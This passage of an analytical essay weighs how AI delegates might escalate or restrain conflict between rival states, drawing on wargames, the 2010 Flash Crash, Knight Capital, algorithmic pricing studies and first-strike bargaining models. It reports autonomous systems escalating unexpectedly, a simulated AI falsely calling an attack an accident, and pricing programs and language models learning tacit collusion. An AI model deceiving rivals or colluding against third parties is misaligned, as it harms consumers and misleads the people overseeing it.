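Competition also pushes both sides to act faster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a cycle in which AI speeds up combat, people find it harder to keep up, and armed forces therefore face more pressure to let AI decide.

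Faster decisions matter much less when the weapons are slow. Suppose aircraft need half an hour to reach their targets and human commanders need ten minutes to choose a response. Twenty successive responses take over 13 hours with human commanders and 10 hours with machines that decide instantly. But if each attack is a cyberattack that takes one second, machines cut the time for 20 responses from more than three hours to 20 seconds. Flash war is therefore most plausible in cyber conflict and at very short range, and much less plausible between fleets that are days apart.

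### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem through a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

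Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

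China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, inflicting more casualties, and declared victory when the ships withdrew out of range. The Americans said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

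RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

The effect of speed is hard to see in Fukuda's list of moves, though. The blockade caused trouble because the Americans could not understand it. The cargo ship and the aircraft were tempting targets because nobody was on board. The United States and Japan, which caused the first deaths, were the side that left most decisions to people.

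The RAND team thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as was mostly true of the United States and Japan. They thought it was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as was mostly true of China. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which could choose when to escalate. A government that cares about winning might therefore prefer the more dangerous arrangement.

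This was one game, and RAND calls the report exploratory. RAND did not run a version with human commanders on every side, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the machines. Games about other kinds of fighting in the same region have also escalated. In a Long Term Strategy Group (2014) game, human players acted out a Chinese seizure of two Japanese islands, and the United States, reluctant at first, committed itself fully after Chinese missile attacks. *Slaughter in the East China Sea* (Peck, 2020) describes a CNAS game in which American forces tried to support Japan without fighting China but could not.

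CSIS argued in 2024 that nobody had really tested the claims about flash war, because the evidence consisted of literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games meant to illustrate the danger rather than measure it. The RAND game shows how confusion over an AI's purpose, or a willingness to shoot at uncrewed vehicles, could lead to war, but it provides little evidence of how often either would.

### Machines that wait

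A machine can analyze a warning quickly without responding right away, which leaves more time to decide. Suppose a missile warning comes ten minutes before impact. If human staff need eight minutes to work out what the sensors show, their leader has two minutes to decide. A delegate that did the same analysis in a few seconds could leave almost the full ten, or use some of the time to check other sensors. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green acknowledge that autonomous systems could shorten the time for decisions but add that they could also give countries more time.

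A delegate could also respond more proportionately than a frightened commander, for example by destroying only the launcher that fired, not the rest of the base. CSIS also argues that because wars are rare, an algorithm trained on past military movements should treat war as an unlikely explanation for any new movement. This is a good reason to expect calm from a delegate that reasons about probabilities, but it is less reassuring about a simple defensive system that fires whenever an object crosses a line.

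Human slowness hasn't always kept the peace. On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. The governments of Germany, Russia, France and Britain exchanged many telegrams over the next twelve days, but all four countries were at war by 4 August. In the feedback model, 20 days are as dangerous as 20 seconds if nobody uses the time to change the response rules.

A simulated crisis over Taiwan suggests that restraint carries a risk too. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares an AI system with human players in the role of America's national security leadership. The humans sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that they considered its attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down. The AI was more cautious, and China invaded. Such a small exercise can't show that caution caused the invasion,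 but GPT-5.2 also lost territory because of its restraint in Payne's open-ended games.

### Brakes that one side can apply

The simplest safeguard is a ceiling on automatic responses. Suppose both systems may act without human approval only up to three times the size of the first action, and each response is again 20% stronger than the last. The first six responses stay below the ceiling, but the seventh would exceed it. At one response a second, people must therefore decide after about six seconds, when the damage is still fairly small.

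A ceiling on what forces may do without orders works badly if the people in charge can't reach them. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account of a 2023 CNAS workshop, notes that each side would probably try to disrupt the other's communications in a war, so uncrewed forces need some ability to act alone. A drone that stops at the ceiling and waits for orders may be an easy target.

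Another option is an enforced delay. If A always waits an hour before it retaliates, and B answers within a second, 20 answers between them take about ten hours. Both governments then have time to intervene, even though only A has slowed down. A therefore gets some benefit from its delay even if it doesn't trust B.

But B can strike again before A responds. If the dispute is over a lost drone, A loses almost nothing by waiting an hour. If B could destroy most of A's air force in that hour, A would be reluctant to wait unless it knew that B would wait too. A delay is therefore hardest to accept in the crises where it would be most useful, because of the danger of being struck first.

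The workshop also considered a "shoot second" posture, in which a state declares that its armed autonomous systems will return fire but never fire first. If both sides kept to this and always knew when they were under fire, no exchange could begin, but one false report of incoming fire would be enough to start one.

### Whether a rival would believe it

A delay or a ceiling may be only a few lines of code, so B can remove it without visibly changing its weapons. From a distance, A can't tell an autonomous drone from one with a human pilot on the ground, because the difference is in the software. A conventional program of the kind described earlier could enforce the delay, but B's soldiers would still guard the computer that runs it.

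Governments may also want their rivals to see that they have loosened human control over their weapons. To signal resolve, RAND's players changed how much autonomy their systems had. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, considers a blockade by weapons that automatically attack anything that comes too close. The blockade is most stable if the weapons behave predictably and the rival understands how close it can come. Sacks also observes that the United States and China develop such weapons in secret, which makes it harder to tell defensive systems from offensive ones.

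Distance is easier to verify than software, because each side can watch a zone with its own radar. If A and B keep autonomous aircraft out of a zone 100 kilometres wide, an aircraft flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cross it. The CNAS workshop discussed such zones, as well as updated rules for encounters at sea. The definition of a military vessel in a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China seems to leave out uncrewed ships. Zones would not help against cyberattacks, for which distance is irrelevant.

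### The US–China incident channel

The workshop's list also included a hotline. In September 2026, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the Chinese statement gave few details.

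The channel was still only a plan on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to give rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). It may not last if it is set up. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that earlier channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

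Even a working hotline between people is too slow to stop a 20-second exchange. It could still help them prevent the next one, especially after a cyberattack, when the victim may not know whether anyone intended the damage. B could use it to say that the damage was an accident.

B could also make this claim falsely, as in Payne's simulated crises. It could make the claim more believable by pulling back the forces involved or letting A examine the records of what B's system did, but either would take much longer than a phone call.

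Edelman, a participant in the US–China dialogue on military AI run by Brookings (2026) and Tsinghua University, says these contacts rest on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other. Mutual interest may be enough to keep a hotline open, because neither side loses much if the other doesn't answer. A promise to hold fire for an hour during an attack requires much more trust, and a hotline gives A no way to check whether B's weapons are waiting.

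## What trading and pricing algorithms show

Most of the evidence about machine speed so far has come from wargames and imagined crises. Markets have a much longer record of machines acting for competing principals. People still handled most financial transactions in the 1990s, but trading in most major markets is now almost entirely electronic. Many landlords and petrol stations also let software set their prices. Most of these programs are far simpler than the delegates considered here, but they are loyal in the same way, since each is meant to make money for the firm that uses it.

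### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American securities and futures markets, investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, separately examines trading in the E-mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, where the trouble began.

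At 2:32 p.m., on an already volatile afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Regulators did not name the company. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

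The times below are Eastern and come mainly from the regulators' joint report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. Fast traders and other buyers absorb the first sales. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls quickly. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to what they hold. |
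| 2:45:28 | After a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, the exchange pauses trading in the E-mini. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price, and so are most shares. |

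The fast traders were 16 accounts out of more than 15,000. They buy and sell all day and try to hold very little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 on sale. Once the traders had bought as much as they wanted, they rapidly passed contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato.

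This trading made the fund's program sell faster. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 2,700 in the next. If the fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, it sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has appeared. Selling in proportion to volume makes sense only if higher volume means the market can absorb more sales, which was not true for those few minutes.

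Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell much further. Even so, their trading followed price changes second by second in the same way as it had over the previous three days. Tests on an ordinary day would therefore have given little warning, because the same behaviour had caused no trouble until somebody tried to sell so much so quickly.

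By 2:45:28 offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The *spread*, the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, is normally a quarter of a point in this market. Duffy (2010), testifying to Congress for the exchange's owner, CME Group, reported that it briefly jumped to 6.5 points. The exchange's software then stopped all trades for five seconds, but traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.

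A five-second pause is too short for managers to confer, but long enough for programs to respond. Buyers who thought the price too low could place orders before further sales pushed it lower. Trading resumed at about 1,056 points, and the price soon rose by more than 40 points. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on anyone switching it off.

Shares were slower to recover. The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many firms' own safety limits had already stopped their programs from trading. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many did that hardly any buyers were left, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. In the military case, a state that pauses alone may similarly leave a gap that makes matters worse. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits and similar short pauses in every equity market.

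### When a halt makes people hurry

American exchanges introduced automatic halts for individual shares in the months after the crash. Such halts, known as *circuit breakers*, have a weakness that appeared most clearly in China. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began suspending trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of opening, and the regulator abandoned the scheme.

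Many observers blamed the rule for the falls. An investor who fears that trading will soon stop has a reason to sell now, and those sales bring the halt closer. It is hard to prove that the rule caused the falls, because investors had other reasons to sell that week. But the same reasoning would apply if A and B had agreed to stop fighting for an hour once the damage in a crisis reached a certain level. A side that wanted to hit one more target would have to do it before the damage reached that level.

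Markets without a common halt can do worse. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, software at cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. The forced sales lowered prices, which triggered more forced sales. Each exchange set its own rules, and nobody had the authority to pause them all. Bitcoin regained part of its losses within days, but this didn't help traders whose bets the software had already closed. Unlike the 2010 crash, this one began with real news, so nobody can say how much of the drop a halt would have prevented.

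### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 involved only the firm's own program, with no interaction with a rival's. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to software that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of this software that counted how many shares had already been traded, and did not retest the software afterwards.

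In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of Knight Capital's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server and activated the old program. Its check for filled orders no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for about 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

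Knight's staff had time to intervene, which people in a flash war would lack. Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not normally read such messages. Senior employees saw enormous holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the program sending the orders. When technicians tried to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

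Knight had no written procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. A government that delayed its delegate's responses by an hour would gain little if its officers were equally unprepared.

The rest of the market stayed fairly calm, although Knight's orders helped to move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%. Other firms used their programs to trade with Knight and profited from its mistake, without needing to know whether Knight meant to place the orders. If B's air defences malfunctioned in the same way and fired at everything in range for 45 minutes, A could not profit from the error, and it would care very much whether B meant to fire.

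### Ordinary days and the race for speed

Crashes are rare, and on ordinary days machines have made trading cheaper. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly for large companies' shares. Ekkehart Boehmer, Kingsley Fong and Juan Wu compared 42 stock markets from 2001 to 2011. They found that algorithmic trading generally made it easier to buy and sell without moving the price and made prices reflect information better, but increased short-term volatility.

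Competition has also led firms to spend heavily on speed. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and public news then makes the share worth £10.01. The firm hurries to cancel its offer while other firms hurry to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even if everyone saw the news at the same instant.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could also see who lost each race. A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms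 won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, but races in 100 shares on one exchange added up to roughly £27 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this, because a firm that expects to lose some races charges more for every trade it offers. The researchers estimate that market designs without these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

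The firms in these races all see the same news, so better intelligence for both sides wouldn't end the contest, though it might settle a dispute over who would win a war. No firm can safely stop buying faster equipment, since the first to stop will lose more races. An exchange could end the race for all of them, but nobody could do the same for states. The exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second and process them together, so that the best price wins instead of the fastest message.

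### Restraint without an agreement

Firms that sell the same product would all like high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the others. The arms race poses the same problem, with restraint in place of high prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could keep prices high without any way to communicate.

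They used a simple method called *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much long-run profit it would make by charging each possible price in each situation, where the situation is the prices that the firms charged last time. After every round it revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just made + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation).

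Here *α* is the weight on new experience and *ρ* is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random, but less often over time. Nothing in its programming specifies that it has a rival or that high prices are desirable.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the high level. This happened with different numbers of firms, unequal costs and uncertain demand.

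A numerical example shows why such retaliation is enough. Suppose two firms each make 10 a round at the high price and 6 at the low price, and a firm that undercuts its rival makes 15 for one round, a gain of 5. If the rival then charges the low price for two rounds before returning to the high price, the firm that undercut loses 4 in each. With *ρ* = 0.95, those losses are worth 4 × (0.95 + 0.9025), or about 7.4, so undercutting doesn't pay. One round of punishment would cost the firm only 3.8, less than the gain from undercutting. A pair of delegates could plausibly use limited retaliation followed by forgiveness to keep an arms race under control without a treaty.

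The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so states would have to train their delegates in simulations, and it is doubtful that what the delegates learned there would carry over to real rivals. In 2022 Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn took pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high and set them against programs from other training runs. The high prices consistently disappeared, because each program had fitted its behaviour too closely to the rival it had trained with. American and Chinese delegates trained in secret would likewise face rivals they had not trained with. Limiting the strategies available to the programs made their cooperation more robust, but rival states would have to accept such limits before training.

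### Petrol stations and language models

Evidence from real shops is scarcer. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices much more often. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins rose by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby and did not rise at stations without any.

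The most informative cases were places with exactly two stations, where margins did not change when only one station adopted the software but rose by about 28% when both did. The increase began roughly a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing. But the researchers never saw the software, so other explanations remain possible, such as both stations having bought it from the same supplier.

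Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing firms and found that prices quickly settled above the competitive level. The models' explanations for their choices often mentioned avoiding a price war. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Equally innocent-looking wording could probably make a government's delegate more restrained or more aggressive, and the government might not notice.

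### Two ways to learn restraint

Restraint is harder when rivals cannot see each other's choices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated this with Q-learning programs that trade in a financial market. Every program knows what an asset is really worth, but if they all trade heavily on that knowledge, the price moves to match the asset's value and little profit is left. They earn more if they all trade lightly. Each program sees only the price, not the others' trades, and the price also moves because of *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

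When there was little noise and the price was informative, the programs learned to trade lightly as long as the price moved moderately. A large movement suggested that somebody had traded heavily, and all of them then traded heavily for a time before returning to light trading.

When there was a lot of noise, this monitoring failed, but the programs still traded lightly because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program that trades heavily will sometimes lose a great deal by bad luck. It then underestimates the profit from heavy trading and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate. Good luck can make an estimate too high, but the program then repeats the strategy and soon corrects the error.

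Restraint based on monitoring weakened as noise increased, while restraint based on the learning flaw strengthened. Both were weaker with more traders. If the pattern holds for states, delegates could restrain each other by threatening retaliation where each side can see what the other does, as with missile silos. In cyberspace, where a state often can't tell an attack from a fault, there might instead be calm because both delegates had wrongly learned that aggression wouldn't benefit them. That calm could end as soon as one side trained its delegate better.

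Better forecasts can also undermine restraint. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports a theoretical argument that firms with better predictions may be more tempted to cut prices when they expect high demand. In the two-firm example, suppose a program foresees one round with twice the usual profits. Undercutting in that round gains 10, while two rounds of punishment cost only 7.4, so they no longer deter it. Three rounds, which cost about 10.8, would be just enough. A delegate that can predict the best week for an attack weakens deterrence in the same way.

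Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement and no intent. That distinction matters for deciding whether a firm has broken the law. For rival states, the absence of an agreement is encouraging, because hostile governments might achieve some restraint without trusting each other or negotiating.

The rivals' gain can still be somebody else's loss. Drivers paid more when German petrol stations competed less, and in the simulated markets trading became more expensive and prices less accurate. Two powers whose delegates learned not to challenge each other might likewise leave each other free to bully smaller neighbours. But restraint between rivals doesn't always harm others. If A and B stop building missiles, their taxpayers gain and nobody has to pay higher prices.

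### How far states resemble traders

The record of trading and pricing algorithms applies almost directly to rival firms that compete on price, but less directly to states, which lack most of the arrangements that keep failures in financial markets small.

| In financial markets | Between rival states |
|---|---|
| Frequent encounters with small stakes | Common for patrols and minor cyber intrusions, but not for wars |
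| One exchange that processes every order | None |
| Automatic halts that bind everybody | Only pauses that each side carries out itself |
| Cancelled trades | Compensation, sometimes, but no way to undo deaths |
| A regulator with records of every trade | None with authority over major powers |
| Recovery within minutes or hours | Possible after a diplomatic row, but not after a major attack |

The regulator may be less useful than it looks. American officials could obtain records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it, but the full findings were released on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, though experts disagree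 about how much difference he made. A and B would have to work out who had started an exchange of fire within minutes, with only part of the evidence.

Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010, but after Knight's failure they cancelled trades in only six stocks, because cancelling a trade takes money from people who made it in good faith. The nearest equivalent between states is compensation. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

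Markets also recover because a falling price attracts buyers. On 6 May, anyone who thought a share was worth $40 could make a large profit by buying it for a few cents, so traders had a strong incentive to buy, which would push the price back up. Escalation between states creates very little incentive to reverse it. When A destroys B's launcher, nobody profits from restoring peace, and B usually has more reason to shoot than before.

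Traders in the E-mini are also anonymous to one another, so a firm that loses money rarely knows whom to blame or punish. A and B have a history, and each will usually assume the other is behind any damage it suffers. A failed firm can also leave the market (Knight merged with a competitor within a year), whereas a state close to collapse may still have nuclear weapons.

Rivalry between states most resembles trading when the encounters are minor. American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea for years, and in 1972 the two governments agreed on rules to prevent collisions. AI delegates that managed thousands of such encounters might learn the kind of limited retaliation that pricing programs learn, and most of their mistakes would be small enough to repair. But a trading firm that loses a race by five millionths of a second loses about £2 and can try again a minute later, while a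 state whose air force is destroyed on the ground may not get another chance.

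## The advantage of striking first

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, which did much to decide the six-day war. When a surprise attack gives such a large advantage, two states can end up at war even though neither has a secret or has misjudged anything.

Suppose A would win a war over the disputed land with probability 0.7 if it struck first, but only 0.4 if B struck first. Each side still loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the land by fighting. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from striking first, so it will accept no less than 0.6 of the land. B would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first, so it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and will accept no less than that. These demands add up to 1.1, which is more than all of the land, so no division satisfies both sides.

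More generally, let *p*<sub>F</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and *p*<sub>S</sub> its chance if B does. A division that both sides prefer to attacking exists only if

*p*<sub>F</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is the *first-strike advantage*, the gain in the chance of winning that comes from attacking before the other side does. Here it is 0.3, which exceeds the combined cost of war, 0.2. If each side has an even chance of attacking first, A expects 0.45 from war and B expects 0.35. Both would prefer to split the land 55 to 45 and exchange binding promises not to attack, but neither can make such a promise.

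A better weapon doesn't necessarily make the advantage of striking first more dangerous. If an AI system raised A's chance of winning by 0.1 whoever struck first, the gap between A's chances when it strikes first and when its rival does would still be 0.3. The advantage does become more dangerous when the two sides would lose less by fighting, and less over-optimism is then enough to start a war.

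### Fear of the other side's attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the *security dilemma* in 1978. A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour arms in response, and the first state may end up no safer than before. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An AI system that finds software flaws clearly meets the second condition, since A could use it to repair its own networks or to break into B's.

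Fear of being attacked can start a war even when a deal is available. Suppose the first-strike advantage is only 0.15, with A winning with probability 0.625 if it strikes first and 0.475 if B does. The two sides settle on 0.55 of the land for A. A surprise attack is worth 0.525 to A, so it prefers peace. But if B attacks, A can expect only 0.375. If *q* is the probability that B will attack, waiting is worth 0.55 − 0.175*q* to A, and A does better to strike once *q* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. B has the same threshold, and it knows that A is reasoning this way.

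The table gives this threshold for other gaps, if war costs each side 0.1 and they settle in the middle of the bargaining range.

| First-strike advantage | Width of the bargaining range | Chance of a rival's attack above which it pays to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Never pays |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

Stability depends on how much advantage each side believes there is in striking first, and that belief may be wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

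### Drones and scattered forces

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, RAND, 2026) divides future warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a case in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Frederick Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number.

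The square law makes surprise very valuable. If A and B have 1,000 identical drones each, and A destroys 300 of B's before the fighting starts, A can destroy the other 700 and have about 714 of its own left. But 1,000 drones at hundreds of scattered sites are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a few dozen aircraft at two airfields.

Burdette and colleagues advise the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and *mission command*, in which local commanders decide how to carry out their orders. They are concerned with fighting well, but such forces are also harder to disable with one blow, which should reduce the advantage of striking first. But I expect cheap drones to offset some of that gain, because they also need less visible preparation before a surprise attack.

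### Cyber offence and defence

To carry out a cyberattack, an attacker must find a flaw in the software and then build an *exploit*, which is a way to use that flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on both steps for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. On about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

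Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world.

AI models have kept getting better at hacking since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find.

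AI has also made a much stronger kind of defence practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input of the permitted kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs apply to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a simplified model of the computer. They wouldn't stop an intruder with a stolen password.

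Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has presented arguments both that AI helps attackers more and that defenders can keep the advantage. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that an attacker's AI can tell at once whether an exploit worked, and that the attacker loses little if it fails (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders, he says, work on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each step. But in its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" if they invest, because they control their own networks and can change them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). By then, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

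Delegation might even help the defence. A government that let its delegate repair networks without asking would remove the delay that worries Chismon, though the delegate's repairs would occasionally cause failures.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that as both sides invest more, the advantage can shift first to the attacker and later to the defender. Suppose B's software has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and B repairs every flaw it finds. If that chance is 10%, A can expect to know of 9 flaws that B has missed. At 50% the number rises to 25, but at 90% it falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1.

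One flaw may be all A needs, however. Even at 99%, A has a 63% chance of holding at least one that B has missed, and the chance falls to about 10% only when each side finds 99.9% of the flaws. (If both use similar AI systems they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps B.)

Faster repair leaves a rival with fewer openings, but it also gives the rival more reason to use each one quickly. Suppose A has a secret way into B's air-defence network. If B has a 10% chance of closing it each month, the opening has about a 53% chance of lasting through six months of talks. If B's monthly chance is 50%, the opening has less than a 2% chance of lasting that long.

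### Submarines and mobile missiles

The most dangerous first strike would destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. States guard against this by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on trucks. AI might be able to combine data from drones and other sensors fast enough to track both. For instance, sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect submarines passing through.

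Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives several reasons why finding the missiles would not be enough. The attacker must send each launcher's location to its own weapons, which then need time to arrive. If that takes 20 minutes and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where the attacker saw it. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Watching even a narrow passage would take so many sensors that better batteries and electronics matter as much as better AI.

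The side that is hiding can use AI too. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) argued that technologies of misdirection were already beating surveillance. If B adds 200 convincing decoys to 50 real launchers, A has to track and hit 250 targets. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. But deception can also involve creating a false signal in a rival's early-warning system, which could start a war.

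Horowitz argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to hand early warning or launch decisions to a system it doesn't fully trust. A more vulnerable state, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate them. This is a prediction, and Horowitz acknowledges there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems. If it is right, better AI surveillance could do harm even without making a disarming strike possible, because it could frighten the weaker side into automating its response.

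### Whether delegates would strike sooner

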